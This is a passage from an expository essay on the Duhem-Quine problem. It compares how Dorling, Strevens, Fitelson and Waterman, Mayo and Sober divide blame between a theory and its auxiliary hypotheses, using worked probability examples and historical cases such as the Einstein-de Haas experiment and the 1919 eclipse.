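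When A starts at 0.6, the conclusion does not depend on a precise value of r. Even if r were ten times as large, at 1/5, T would end at 0.87 and A at 0.03. The conclusion is less secure at the top of Dorling's range. With P(T) at 0.9, P(A) at 0.99 and r at 1/5, T falls to 0.30 and A only to 0.66, so T loses more probability than A. Somebody who was nearly certain that tidal friction was negligible would therefore have needed a careful estimate of r, the number for which Dorling has the least direct evidence.

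A loss can also look smaller than it is when the probability starts near 1. In the second row of the table, T falls only from 0.9 to 0.75, but its odds fall from 9 to about 3. Dorling's own example is a hypothesis at 0.95 that becomes three times as likely to be false. It ends at 0.85, whereas a hypothesis that starts at 0.75 ends at 0.25 after the same change. He prefers to compare the factors by which the odds change. For the original priors, these are 100/103 for T and 1/500 for A.

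Colin Howson and Peter Urbach took up Dorling's solution in "The Duhem Problem Solved by Bayesian Means", a section of their 1989 book. Mayo (1996) reports in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* that they applied it to their own example, with similar figures, and concluded that the Bayesian model is "essentially correct" because it agrees with real cases. That is a strong conclusion to draw from examples whose probabilities philosophers estimated afterwards, knowing how the scientists had reacted. Mayo also quotes John Earman, who spoke more cautiously of a "highly qualified success". Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, defends Bayesianism but doubts that Dorling's reconstruction would have impressed Lakatos, who had taught both Howson and Urbach. Strevens objects that the calculation mixes the refutation of the pair with other evidence that F carries,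 and Mayo objects that the probabilities still need a justification.

### When rivals explain the failure easily

Dorling thinks blaming the auxiliary is often rational in physics and usually irrational in the social sciences, where plausible rival theories that predict the awkward result are easy to find. In his main example, Karl Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline in the long run under capitalism, but they rose.

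A defender could blame an auxiliary, for instance the assumption that workers had too little power to win higher wages. But Marx needed the decline to predict a revolution, so he must have given the auxiliary a probability close to 1. Nearly all the rival theories led people to expect rising living standards. If r is 1 and P(A) is 0.95, the failed prediction multiplies the odds of T by 0.05, which lowers even a prior probability of 0.9 to 0.31.

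He gives a similar account of Freud, who inferred from a patient's dream that the patient had seen his parents having sex in a particular way. In Dorling's telling the parents denied it, and Freud could appeal to repression. The denial is just what one would expect from honest parents if Freud was wrong, so r is again close to 1. (Dorling assigns the dream, which was about white wolves, to the boy known as Little Hans, but it belongs to another of Freud's patients, the Wolf Man.)

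The contrast between fields is too broad, since the formulas contain no term for the field. A theory in physics can fall as far as Marx's if its rivals predict the result, and one in social science can fall as little as Newton's if the result is just as improbable under its rivals. One has to estimate r separately for each failed prediction.

### Why the formulas work only once

The formulas assume that T and A are independent, but the failure makes them dependent by ruling out the possibility that both are true. Updating on a second result therefore requires the full table of combinations.

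Dorling illustrates this with two experiments on quantum theory, using figures chosen to make the case look as paradoxical as possible. Quantum theory predicts certain correlations that a family of rival theories rules out. Let T be quantum theory, with a prior of 0.45, and let A be the hypothesis that the apparatus used by the physicist Holt is sensitive enough to detect the correlations, with a prior of 0.8. Holt found no correlations. The rival theories predicted this, and an insensitive apparatus would give the same result on any theory, so r is 1. The probability of T falls to 0.14 and that of A to 0.69. Holt's confidence in his apparatus therefore falls even though, in Dorling's version, it gave the result he was hoping for.

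John Clauser then found the correlations with a different apparatus. Dorling's figures for this second experiment multiply the odds of T by about 50, which takes T up to 0.89. If T and A were still independent, Clauser's result would leave Holt's apparatus at 0.69, because it came from other equipment. But A can now be true only if T is false, and T is false with a probability of just 0.11. The full table puts A at about 0.09. (Dorling prints 7%, which does not quite follow from his own numbers.)

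### When a failed prediction raises the theory's probability

The assumption that F is equally probable on T and its rivals once A is gone does not always hold. A failed prediction can be wrong in a way that only T would lead one to expect. Without this assumption, the formula for T becomes

new odds of T = P(F | T and not-A) / [P(F | not-T and not-A) + P(F | not-T and A) × odds of A] × old odds of T

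If the numerator is larger than the denominator, the failure raises the probability of T. Dorling credits the biologist Hal Caswell with pointing out to him that this could happen and had happened with some results in evolutionary biology.

The chemist could run into such a case. Suppose she records that the powder melted at 78 °C. Broken thermometers are often only slightly off, so if the powder is X and the thermometer is broken, a reading of 78 has a probability of 0.2. Few of the other compounds melt there, so if the powder is not X, the reading has a probability of 0.005 in either state of the thermometer. The odds of T are then multiplied by

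0.2 / (0.005 + 0.005 × 9) = 4

and T rises from 0.70 to 0.90, although the requirement that the powder melt at 80 has failed.

Some results would still lower T's probability. If the chemist learned only that the powder did not melt at 80, T would drop to 0.13. That figure is an average over all the ways the test could fail, and a reading of 78 accounts for a small part of it. The other failures would leave T at about 0.08. Dorling says more generally that learning only that the prediction failed would count against the theory, as would some other results, and that a success would have helped it more than the near miss did.

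Dorling's most striking example is Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas's experiment on the cause of magnetism. André-Marie Ampère had suggested that tiny electric currents circulating inside magnets make them magnetic. If these currents consist of orbiting electrons, they carry angular momentum, so reversing the magnetization of an iron rod hanging from a fiber should make the rod twist. As Dorling tells it, the rod behaved as expected, except that the result was off by a factor of 2. The calculation was too simple to contain a mistake, and no physical disturbance seemed to explain the discrepancy.

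Let T say that magnetism comes from circulating currents, and let A say that no mysterious extra cause is at work. Dorling puts the odds of A at 1000 or more. Suppose they are exactly 1000, that F has a probability of 0.5 if T is true and A is false, and that it has a probability of 0.00001 if T is false, with or without the extra cause. The odds of T are then multiplied by

0.5 / (0.00001 + 0.00001 × 1000) = 0.5 / 0.01001, or about 50

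A theory that started at 0.5 would end at 0.98, and A would fall from 0.999 to about 0.02. The outcome depends heavily on the smallest of these numbers, the probability of F if T is false. Dorling says only that it is "considerably less" than one in a thousand. With the other figures as above, a probability of one in two thousand would leave T almost unchanged, and one in a thousand would halve its odds.

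### What Einstein and de Haas reported

The experiment did not go as Dorling describes. Physicists express its result as a number g, which is 1 if orbiting electrons alone produce the magnetism. Galison (1982), in *Theoretical Predispositions in Experimental Physics*, shows that Einstein and de Haas reported a g of 1.02 in 1915, with an uncertainty of 0.10, and announced a successful prediction. They had left out an earlier run that gave about 1.4, and three data points that would have raised the reported figure by about 5%.

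The factor of 2 came from other laboratories. John Quincy Stewart found a g of about 2.0 in 1918, Emil Beck 1.9 in 1919 and G. Arvidsson 2.1 in 1920. De Haas repeated the experiment in 1921 and got 1.5 and then 1.1. *Ampère's Molecular Currents*, an editorial note in Einstein's collected papers, says that the evidence for 2 eventually became overwhelming and led physicists to conclude that the 1915 experiment was flawed.

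Dorling's argument could still apply to the later measurements, but the physicists who made them did not treat them as a clear victory for the theory. Galison writes that the results cast doubt on the simple model of orbiting electrons. Stewart concluded that positive charges must be circulating too, and Beck considered both that idea and a new type of electron. The 1923 paper *The magnitude of the gyromagnetic ratio* also called for a new interpretation of the result. These physicists kept the idea that charges moving inside matter cause magnetism, but looked for a different account of which charges move and how. A g of 2 may well have supported T if T is only this general idea, but it counted against T if T is the claim that orbiting electrons alone are responsible. Physicists later attributed most of the effect to the electron's spin.

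The history also makes odds of 1000 for A look too high. Einstein and de Haas listed several disturbances that could have spoiled the experiment. Galison estimated that if they had not cancelled the earth's magnetic field, a 1% tilt of the rod relative to the coil would have produced a twisting force about two thousand times as strong as the one they wanted to measure. Such a disturbance could also twist a rod that contained no circulating currents, so F is no longer nearly impossible when T is false. If a disturbance would produce the observed twist half as often without the currents as with them, the result can at most double the odds of T, however improbable it would be in an undisturbed experiment.

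## Separating the refutation from the rest of the evidence

A scientist who sees a test fail usually learns more than that T and A are not both true. Suppose the chemist, before heating her powder, finds a note from a colleague she trusts completely: "Your thermometer works, but that powder isn't X." T and A cannot both be true, and the probability of T falls from 0.70 to zero. If the colleague had written instead, "The powder is X, but your thermometer is broken", T and A could not both have been true either, but the probability of T would have risen to 1. Both notes refute the pair, so the difference in T's probability must come from what else the colleague wrote.

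Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), calls such additional influences Newstein effects, after a case he invented. He objects that Dorling's solution includes them. In the moon calculation, for example, A fell to 0.003 largely because hardly any rival of Newton's theory could account for the observed acceleration if tidal friction was negligible. This is information about how F bears on each hypothesis separately, beyond the fact that F rules out the pair. Strevens argues that a solution that relies on it begs the question against anyone who thinks the problem has no solution, because a calculation that starts from separate effects on T and A already assumes that the Quine-Duhem thesis is false.

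### The partial posterior

Strevens's alternative is to calculate what the refutation would do by itself. The partial posterior, written Q(T), is the probability T would have if the evidence said only that T and A are not both true. If T is true and the pair is false, A must be false. So

Q(T) = P(T and not-A) / P(not both) = P(T)(1 − P(A | T)) / (1 − P(A | T) P(T))

The chemist can find Q from her table by striking out the row in which the powder is X and the thermometer is sound, and keeping the other three in their old proportions of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.03. These add up to 0.37. T holds only in the first of them, so Q(T) is 0.07/0.37, or about 0.19. A holds only in the second, so Q(A) is 0.27/0.37, or about 0.73.

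The full calculation gave T a probability of 0.13 and A a probability of 0.81. She can now split each change into two steps. The refutation lowers the probability of T from 0.70 to 0.19, and the rest of what she knows about F lowers it to 0.13. The refutation also lowers the probability of A, from 0.90 to 0.73, but the rest of what she knows about F raises it to 0.81. It rises because a sound thermometer with some other powder produces a failure 80% of the time, and a broken thermometer only half the time.

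The odds form is simpler:

new odds of T = (1 − P(A | T)) × old odds of T

If T is false, the pair is false, and if T is true, the pair is false with probability 1 − P(A | T). The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 − P(A | T), which cannot exceed 1, so the refutation never raises the probability of T. It lowers the probability of T more when A is more probable given T. If A has a probability of 0.6 given T, the odds of T fall to 40% of what they were, and if A has a probability of 0.99, they fall to 1%. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger 2018) reports the advice Strevens draws from this, which is to test theories with the most probable auxiliaries available, since otherwise a failure mostly lowers the probability of the auxiliary.

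The full posterior need not behave like this, since the reading of 78 °C raised the probability of T to 0.90. That reading refutes the pair as fully as any other failed prediction, so the partial posterior is again 0.19.

The formula contains P(A | T), so it does not require T and A to be independent. This is useful because, according to Strevens, as reported by Dietrich and Honenberger, a theory and assumptions about the equipment used to test it are usually not independent. If X gave off a vapor that damaged thermometers, the chemist might put P(A | T) at 0.8, and Q(T) would be 0.32 instead of 0.19.

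When T and A are independent, Dorling's formulas with r = 1 give the partial posterior. In his setup, F is then equally probable in each of the three cases it doesn't rule out, so learning F has the same effect as learning that T and A are not both true.

### How close the partial posterior comes to the full one

Whether the partial posterior is a good substitute for the full one depends on a single ratio. F cannot occur if T and A are both true, so

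P(T and F) = P(F | T and not-A) × P(T and not-A)

P(F) = P(F | not both) × P(not both)

Dividing the first line by the second gives

P(T | F) = [P(F | T and not-A) / P(F | not both)] × Q(T)

If the ratio in brackets is 1, the two posteriors are equal. Write it as 1 + ε. The gap between them is then ε × Q(T), and since Q(T) is at most 1,

|P(T | F) − Q(T)| ≤ |ε|

(Strevens prints this bound without the absolute values, and in that form it fails when ε is negative.)

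Strevens argues that the ratio is often close to 1 when A concerns the experimental conditions. If T is true but the apparatus is not working as assumed, T gives little indication of what the apparatus will show, so the scientist has to make a rough guess about F. If she knows only that T and A are not both true, she has also lost her one definite prediction and has to make much the same guess. The two probabilities in the ratio should therefore be similar.

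The first half of this argument seems right, but the second half leaves out a case. "Not both" includes the possibility that the apparatus works and T is false, and a scientist may have good reason to think F very probable or very improbable in that case. For the chemist, P(F | T and not-A) is 0.5 and P(F | not both) is 0.266 / 0.37, or 0.72. The ratio is 0.70, so ε is −0.30, even though her auxiliary is a clear example of an experimental condition. The resulting gap of 0.06 is small mainly because Q(T) is small.

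The table compares the two posteriors for her test and for two of Dorling's sets of priors, each with r = 1/50.

| Case | Prior of T | Prior of A | Partial posterior of T | Full posterior of T | Partial posterior of A | Full posterior of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.189 | 0.132 | 0.730 | 0.812 |
| Moon, A moderately probable | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.783 | 0.897 | 0.130 | 0.003 |
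| Moon, A nearly certain | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.083 | 0.751 | 0.908 | 0.165 |

In the middle row, the ratio for T is 1.147. T's two posteriors differ by 0.115, which is within the bound of 0.147, and both calculations leave T probable and A improbable. Most of T's apparent loss under the partial posterior disappears once the calculation takes the weakness of the rivals into account.

The approximation does much worse in the last row. Someone who is almost sure that tidal friction is negligible would conclude from the refutation alone that Newton's theory is probably false, while the full calculation leaves the theory with a probability of 0.75. The ratio is about 9.1, so the bound is 8.1, and a bound above 1 doesn't constrain the difference between two probabilities. Strevens's argument may not be meant for this case, since tidal friction is a background condition in nature rather than a fault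 in a telescope. But he also recommends using a near-certain auxiliary to test a theory, and a scientist who follows that advice still has to check how the rivals would explain a failure.

### The eleven-ticket lottery

*Bayesian confirmation and auxiliary hypotheses revisited* (2005), by Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman, criticizes the approximation. Its first theorem concerns the idealized case in which F affects T and A only by refuting their conjunction. In that case, F counts more heavily against whichever of the two had the lower prior probability.

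This follows from the odds form. The odds of T fall by the factor 1 − P(A | T), and those of A by the factor 1 − P(T | A). Since P(A | T) is P(T and A) / P(T), and P(T | A) is P(T and A) / P(A), the hypothesis with the smaller prior has the larger conditional probability and takes the larger cut. The same holds for the probability each one loses, which for T is

P(T) − Q(T) = P(T and A)(1 − P(T)) / (1 − P(T and A))

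and for A is the same expression with P(A) in place of P(T) in the second bracket.

Dorling had warned against expecting this, but the expectation is always correct in Strevens's idealized case. The two accounts cannot both be right about an actual failure, such as the one in the last row of the table, where the blame falls on Newton's theory under Strevens's idealization but on the auxiliary in Dorling's calculation.

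Fitelson and Waterman's counterexample, which Dietrich and Honenberger reproduce, is a fair lottery with eleven tickets. In the notation used here:

- T says that the winning ticket is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 11.
- A says that it is 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9.
- F says that it is 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 or 9.

T and A each cover six of the eleven tickets, so both start with a probability of 6/11, or 0.545. They are both true only if ticket 4 or 5 wins, and F excludes those two tickets, so F refutes the pair. If a player learned only that T and A were not both true, nine tickets would remain. T would cover 1, 2, 3 and 11, and A would cover 6, 7, 8 and 9, so each would have a partial posterior of 4/9, or 0.444.

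F also excludes tickets 10 and 11. Ticket 10 belonged to neither hypothesis, so removing it raises both to 4/8. Ticket 11 belonged only to T, so removing it leaves T with three of the remaining seven tickets and A with four. The full posteriors are 3/7 (0.429) for T and 4/7 (0.571) for A. T and A had equal priors but now have unequal posteriors, and A is more probable than it was before the refutation.

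The approximation is off by only 0.016 for T, but it gets the direction of the change wrong for A, where the partial posterior falls by 0.10 while the true probability rises by 0.03. Dividing blame between T and A therefore requires checking both hypotheses, because the ratio can be close to 1 for T but not for A.

Strevens's formula correctly gives the effect of excluding tickets 4 and 5, so the lottery does not refute it. The lottery shows that a refutation can come with other information that changes the division of blame, as Strevens himself had said. Dietrich and Honenberger nevertheless think the example's simplicity suggests that his conditions are rather narrow. They also report Fitelson and Waterman's more general complaint that, under these conditions, the new probabilities follow from the priors alone and the evidence becomes irrelevant. That is slightly too strong, since a scientist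 needs F to know that the pair is false, but two very different results that refute the pair do give the same partial posterior.

### Ratios, differences and measures of confirmation

Strevens replied in 2005 that two probabilities can be close because their ratio is near 1 or because their difference is near 0. The distinction matters for small probabilities, whose ratio can be far from 1 even when their difference is near 0. In the middle row of the table, A's partial and full posteriors are 0.130 and 0.003. They differ by 0.127, about the same as the gap for T, but the partial posterior is more than forty times the full one.

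In *Comparative Bayesian confirmation and the Quine–Duhem problem* (2007), Fitelson and Waterman conceded the point for the second theorem of their first paper. They still thought Strevens had not answered their main worries, and they offered a new result, Theorem 3*, about likelihood-ratio measures of confirmation.

A measure of confirmation is a rule for saying how strongly evidence supports or undermines a hypothesis, as opposed to how probable the hypothesis ends up. *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox* (2013) traces this distinction to Rudolf Carnap, who noted that "to confirm" can mean making a hypothesis firm or making it firmer. Evidence can make a hypothesis firmer and still leave it less probable than its negation. Most Bayesians mean "making firmer", but they disagree about how to measure it. Three common measures are:

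- the difference, P(T | F) − P(T)
- the ratio, P(T | F) / P(T)
- the likelihood ratio, P(F | T) / P(F | not-T), which is also the factor by which the odds of T change

The difference, ratio and likelihood ratio measures agree on whether F raised or lowered the probability of a hypothesis, but they can differ on which of two hypotheses it damaged more. When r was 1/5 and A nearly certain, Dorling's formulas lowered the probability of T from 0.9 to 0.30 and that of A from 0.99 to 0.66. F damaged T more by the difference measure, and also by the ratio measure, since T kept a third of its probability and A two thirds. But F damaged A more by the likelihood ratio, since the odds of T fell to about a twenty-first of their earlier value and the odds of A to about a fiftieth.

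If only the refutation counts, this disagreement cannot arise. All three measures then assign more blame to the hypothesis with the lower prior, so Fitelson and Waterman's first theorem holds for each of them.

The choice of measure also affects how good the approximation is. Suppose Q(T) is 0.95 and ε is 0.05. The full posterior is 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975, which is less than 0.05 above Q(T). But the odds rise from 19 to 399, so the likelihood ratio for the full evidence is 21 times the one for the refutation alone. Strevens's bound limits the error in the probability but not in the odds. In the moon case, the posteriors are only 0.115 apart, but the refutation alone multiplies the odds of T by 0.4, while the full evidence multiplies them by 0.97.

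The likelihood ratio is the most useful of the three for someone combining several pieces of evidence, because likelihood ratios multiply. An error in the first ratio carries over to every later result. For a single decision that depends on the probability of T, the error in the posterior matters more, and Strevens's bound is the relevant one.

### What the two sides were trying to solve

Strevens wanted to answer someone who denies that the blame for a refuted pair can be divided, so it makes sense for him to consider only the refutation. Fitelson and Waterman wanted to know how an actual failure should change confidence in T and in A, which requires including the other evidence as well.

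Dietrich and Honenberger describe these as two forms of Duhem's problem. In the logical form, a person knows only that T and A together entail a result that did not occur. In the epistemic form, she also has information about how well supported T, A and their rivals are. Dietrich and Honenberger agree with Duhem that the logical form has no solution, and they conclude that every proposed solution, including the Bayesian ones, adds information. In their view, Strevens's solution differs from Dorling's only in how much information it allows. Dietrich and Honenberger side with Dorling and with Fitelson and Waterman, because scientists have a lot of information and should use it. A student paper, *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, also compares the two solutions and prefers Dorling's.

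Their argument weakens Strevens's charge of begging the question. The partial posterior also requires separate probabilities for T and A before the test, and someone who believes that evidence has only ever borne on whole groups of hypotheses could ask where they came from. Strevens can show that anyone who has such priors must divide the blame between T and A in a definite way, but this will not persuade a critic who rejects the priors.

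A case from early genetics, which Dietrich and Honenberger take from the philosopher Lindley Darden, shows how much a scientist can miss by considering only the refutation. In Mendel's theory, crossing two hybrid yellow mice should give three yellow offspring for every one of another color, and a third of the yellow ones should have inherited yellow from both parents. In 1905 Lucien Cuénot reported a ratio of about 2.55 to 1 and found no mice that had inherited yellow from both parents. W. E. Castle and C. C. Little later proposed that embryos with two yellow factors died. Geneticists had unknowingly assumed that all the offspring were equally likely to survive.

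Let T be Mendel's theory and A this assumption about survival. Suppose a geneticist gave T a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.98 given T. The refutation alone would lower the probability of T to 0.15. But if pure yellow embryos die, T implies that nobody will find a pure yellow mouse, that the ratio will drop toward 2 to 1, and that litters will be smaller, as they were in Cuénot's crosses. The partial posterior leaves out this evidence, which a full calculation would count in T's favor. Cuénot had a rival explanation, that egg and sperm cells carrying yellow did not unite, so the absence of pure yellow mice did not settle the matter by itself. The small litters gave Castle and Little extra support.

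Some recent work avoids dividing the blame, at least at first. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) assigns posterior probabilities to whole theoretical structures instead of isolated hypotheses, and treats falsification as the case in which one structure becomes negligibly probable compared with another. The chemist could treat each row of her table as such a structure. After the failure, "X with a broken thermometer" has a probability of 0.13, "not X with a sound thermometer" 0.81, and "not X with a broken thermometer" 0.06. This is a good way to keep track of the evidence, but to decide whether to label the jar, she still has to add up the rows in which the powder is X.

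Boge, in *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, studies the reverse problem of whether evidence that supports a whole hypothesis also supports its parts. He argues that it does not support a given part if it gives at least equal support to a rival hypothesis that lacks that part. He also does not count every rise in probability as confirmation. Strevens similarly sets aside the changes in T's probability that the refutation did not cause.

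The Bayesian account of auxiliaries has also been used in psychology. Gershman (2019), citing both Dorling and Strevens, uses it to study why people's beliefs resist contrary evidence. On either calculation, a person who trusts a theory more than its auxiliaries should sometimes keep the theory despite such evidence, so this resistance is not always the flaw in reasoning that psychologists often take it to be.

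### Which number to use

Someone deciding whether T is true should use the full posterior whenever she can estimate the likelihoods, because the partial posterior by design omits some of what she has learned.

The case for the partial posterior is that it requires only P(T) and P(A | T), while the full posterior also requires the probability of F under the rivals of T. Dietrich and Honenberger cite Mayo's objection that this last probability is often arbitrary, because a philosopher can change it by adding or removing alternative theories. But someone who reports Q(T) as her confidence in T is still, in effect, assuming that F is as probable when T is true and A is false as it is on average over all the surviving cases.

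If she does not know whether that is so, a range is more informative than either posterior. Suppose the chemist has no idea how many of the other candidate compounds melt at 80 °C. She still thinks that a broken thermometer gives F half the time, and she writes x for the probability of F if the powder is not X and the thermometer is sound. Then

P(T | F) = 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.015 + 0.27x)

If all the other compounds melt at 80, x is 0 and the probability of T stays at 0.70. If none do, x is 1 and it falls to 0.11. The partial posterior of 0.19 is the value for x = 0.5. She can see from this range that the other compounds' melting points matter a great deal, and she can look them up.

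The partial posterior is also useful before a test, when she is choosing auxiliaries and does not yet know how the prediction might fail. After the test, she can compare Q(T) with P(T | F) to explain her verdict to someone who disagrees. If most of the change comes from the refutation, they probably disagree about the priors of T and A. If most of it comes from the second step, they should compare their estimates of how probable F was under each surviving combination. She should not multiply the odds from Q(T) by the full likelihood ratio, because that would count the refutation twice.

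## Finding the numbers by testing the auxiliaries

Two people who compare their estimates in this way may still disagree. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks that Duhem's problem lies in this disagreement, and that the Bayesian calculation begins only after somebody has settled it. Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, calls Dorling's moon calculation a homework problem in which the student knows which hypothesis the scientists blamed and has to find probabilities that give the same answer. But swapping all the figures for Newton's theory and the tidal auxiliary reverses the result, leaving the auxiliary with a probability of 0.897 and Newton's theory with 0.003.

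Mayo also doubts that anyone could supply the inputs. Astronomers already knew the moon's acceleration, so Dorling has to ask what odds they would have given on it before its discovery, and Mayo has no idea how to set such odds. A prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory also leaves only 0.1 for all other theories combined, including those that nobody has thought of. For this reason, the philosopher Abner Shimony advised giving hypotheses under test fairly low priors.

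### Severe tests

Mayo's alternative, error statistics, uses probability to describe how often a test procedure goes wrong, not how confident anyone should be in a hypothesis. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the result fits it and the procedure would very probably have given a worse fit had the hypothesis been false.

Suppose the chemist wants to show that her thermometer is sound. She could melt a reference compound whose melting point she knows to be 80 °C. If few faulty thermometers would read 80 °C as the compound melts, that reading is good evidence that hers is sound. Inspecting the glass for cracks is not a severe test, because a thermometer with a misprinted scale would also pass.

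She can do this without any opinion about the powder. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to judge an illness by its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart. Mayo accepts the comparison but points out that a doctor can test for strep throat without first listing every other illness that might explain the symptoms.

The same standard applies to blaming an auxiliary. Mayo distinguishes between having evidence that an auxiliary is false and merely being unable to rule this out. In the moon case, she thinks the mismatch justified only the weaker conclusion, which was enough to stop astronomers from rejecting Newton's theory. Dorling's figure of 0.003 implies much more, that some neglected influence, such as tidal friction, was almost certainly at work. Mayo would ask for direct evidence that the influence exists and is large enough to explain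 the mismatch.

Sometimes a scientist can test a suspected cause by creating the conditions in which it is most likely to produce the anomaly. If the anomaly does not appear, she can no longer blame that cause. A defender can always invent a reason why it did not appear, but in Mayo's view the defender then has to test that reason as well.

### The 1919 eclipse plates

Mayo's main example is the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919, when British astronomers measured how far the sun bends passing starlight. *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (1920), the report by Frank Dyson, Arthur Eddington and Charles Davidson, lists three possibilities the expeditions particularly wanted to tell apart. Gravity might not affect light. It might pull on light as it pulls on ordinary matter, which under Newton's law would shift the apparent position of a star at the sun's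 edge by about 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Or Einstein's general relativity might be right, which would double the shift to about 1.75 arcseconds.

One team went to the island of Príncipe, off West Africa, and another took two instruments to Sobral in Brazil. Astronomers at Greenwich remeasured the Sobral plates in the 1970s with a modern machine.

| Instrument | Shift reported after the eclipse | Shift published in 1979 |
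|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch lens | 1.98 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Sobral, astrographic lens | 0.93 | 1.55 ± 0.34 |
| Príncipe, astrographic lens | about 1.6 | |

The wide-field astrographic lens at Sobral gave a result close to Newton's value. The astronomers set this result aside and blamed the mirror that reflected starlight into the instrument.

The Sobral team noticed the fault before they knew the result. At three o'clock on the morning after the eclipse, they developed four of the plates and recorded "a serious change of focus", which they attributed to uneven expansion of the mirror in the sun's heat. Dyson reported the problem at a meeting in June, before his staff measured the plates in September. When the team photographed the same stars again about two months after the eclipse, the instrument was back in focus.

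The focus mattered because the astronomers were comparing the eclipse plates with these later ones. A change in magnification between the two sets moves the stars outward on the plate, much as the bending of light does. The patterns differ in principle, since bending moves the stars nearest the sun most, while magnification moves those farthest from the center most. But the images were so streaky that the astronomers measured them in only one direction. They got 0.93 when they allowed for a change in magnification, and 1.52 when they assumed that the images were merely blurred.

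Mayo says the claim that the mirror was at fault passed a severe test. That seems right if the claim is only that the plates were unreliable. It is less clear that anyone in 1919 could show how far the fault had moved the result, because a real change in magnification would have left a value near Newton's. The later measurement of 1.55 favors Einstein, but not overwhelmingly. If its errors are normally distributed, it is about six times as probable under Einstein's prediction as under Newton's.

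*The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, 2020) reports that expert astronomers accepted the result at the time. Critics later accused Eddington, who favored Einstein's theory, of throwing out inconvenient data. But Scientific American's *Did Researchers Cook Data from the First Test of General Relativity?* describes letters indicating that Dyson, who was ambivalent about the theory, first excluded the 0.93 result. When Dyson later proposed averaging all three results, Eddington objected because this would have given weight to the suspect plates.

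Newton's defenders had an auxiliary to blame too, the assumption that only gravity was bending the light. The physicist Oliver Lodge believed in an ether through which he hoped to communicate with his dead son. Mayo argues that, given his degrees of belief, Bayes' theorem would have let him be almost certain that some other cause explained the shift. His colleagues instead spent about three years testing the proposed causes one at a time. One proposal, that cool air in the moon's shadow acted as a lens, required a large drop in temperature that nobody had observed.

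### Sober's comparison without priors

Sober also wants to avoid subjective priors, but he keeps the likelihoods. In *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, he adds a second tuberculosis test, made in Middleton, to the one from Madison. A patient tests positive, but nobody knows which company's kit the clinic used. The probabilities of a positive result are:

| Patient | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
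|---|---|---|
| Has tuberculosis | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Does not have tuberculosis | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The result is about 500 times more probable with tuberculosis than without it if the kit came from Madison, and about 200 times if it came from Middleton, so it favors tuberculosis whichever kit the clinic used. It is much weaker evidence about the kit, since it slightly favors Madison if the patient is ill and favors Middleton by 5 to 2 if the patient is healthy. These comparisons require no prior probability for the hypothesis or the auxiliary, and they show that a single result can bear differently on the two. Sober takes this to refute the holist claim that it never can.

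The chemist can make the same comparison. F counts against X if her thermometer is sound and is neutral if the thermometer is broken. F is evidence that the thermometer is broken if the powder is X, and that it is sound if the powder is not X.

Testing the auxiliaries does not always work. If an instrument indicates that the angles of a triangle add up to more than 180°, space may be curved, or space may be flat and some universal force may be distorting the measurement. When both combinations make the reading equally probable, we cannot use likelihoods to choose between them. Sober accepts that holism is right about such cases, but considers them exceptional in science.

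He uses a different method for hypotheses with adjustable parameters. "Pressure rises linearly with temperature" does not say which line is correct, so its likelihood is an average over all possible lines, and there may be no objective way to weight them. The Akaike information criterion avoids this average. It fits the best line to the data and then penalizes the hypothesis for each parameter it had to fit. In the usual form the score is

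AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the likelihood of the best fit. A lower score means that the model should predict new data more accurately.

Sober's example is whether humans are more closely related to chimpanzees than to gorillas. A family tree predicts nothing about DNA without an auxiliary model of how DNA changes. One model gives every change the same probability, and another lets the probabilities differ. A biologist can score each tree with each model, and one tree may do better with both. But the score estimates predictive accuracy, not the probability that the tree is correct.

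### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can agree that scientists should test auxiliaries separately, since the outcome is further evidence about A. Suppose a sound thermometer always passes the check with the reference compound and a broken one passes one time in eleven. A pass multiplies the odds of A by 11, from 9 to 99, so P(A) rises from 0.9 to 0.99. If the melting test then fails, P(T) ends at 0.014 instead of 0.13.

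The order does not matter here. If the chemist checks the thermometer only after the failure, she divides the two rows with a broken thermometer by 11 and again gets 0.014. If the thermometer fails the check, the probability of T returns to 0.70, as it did when she found the crack.

The calculation also shows why passing a severe check raises P(A) more. If a broken thermometer has a 90% chance of passing an inspection for cracks, a pass raises P(A) only from 0.90 to 0.91. Mayo's severity depends on the probability that a broken thermometer would pass, which is also the denominator of the Bayesian likelihood ratio.

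The two sides still disagree about the prior. Colin Howson argued that people who use tests want to know how probable a hypothesis is, and that error rates cannot supply this. Mayo (1997), in *Response to Howson and Laudan*, answers that error statisticians deliberately avoid such probabilities. She adapts his example of a group in which 99.9% of students are not ready for college. Ready students always pass an admissions test, and unready ones pass 5% of the time. Mary, picked at random from this group, passes. The odds that she is unready fall from 999 to 1 to about 50 to 1, so the probability that she is unready is still 98%.

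Howson takes the result to indicate that Mary is unready. Mayo objects that he would say so whether she passed or failed, so the test gave her no chance to show that she was ready. Both have a point, because they are answering different questions. Mary's pass is strong evidence that she is ready, since it cut the odds against her by a factor of 20, but it does not outweigh the extreme initial odds. The chemist must likewise decide whether the share of bad thermometers in the laboratory should affect her view of her own thermometer.

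### The rivals nobody has listed

The most serious dispute concerns P(F | not-T) when not-T includes theories that nobody has formulated. Mayo calls this probability the Bayesian catchall factor. She quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who found it "utterly intractable" because estimating it would require predicting the future history of science. Salmon proposed comparing only theories that somebody has stated:

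P(T1 | F) / P(T2 | F) = [P(T1) / P(T2)] × [P(F | T1) / P(F | T2)]

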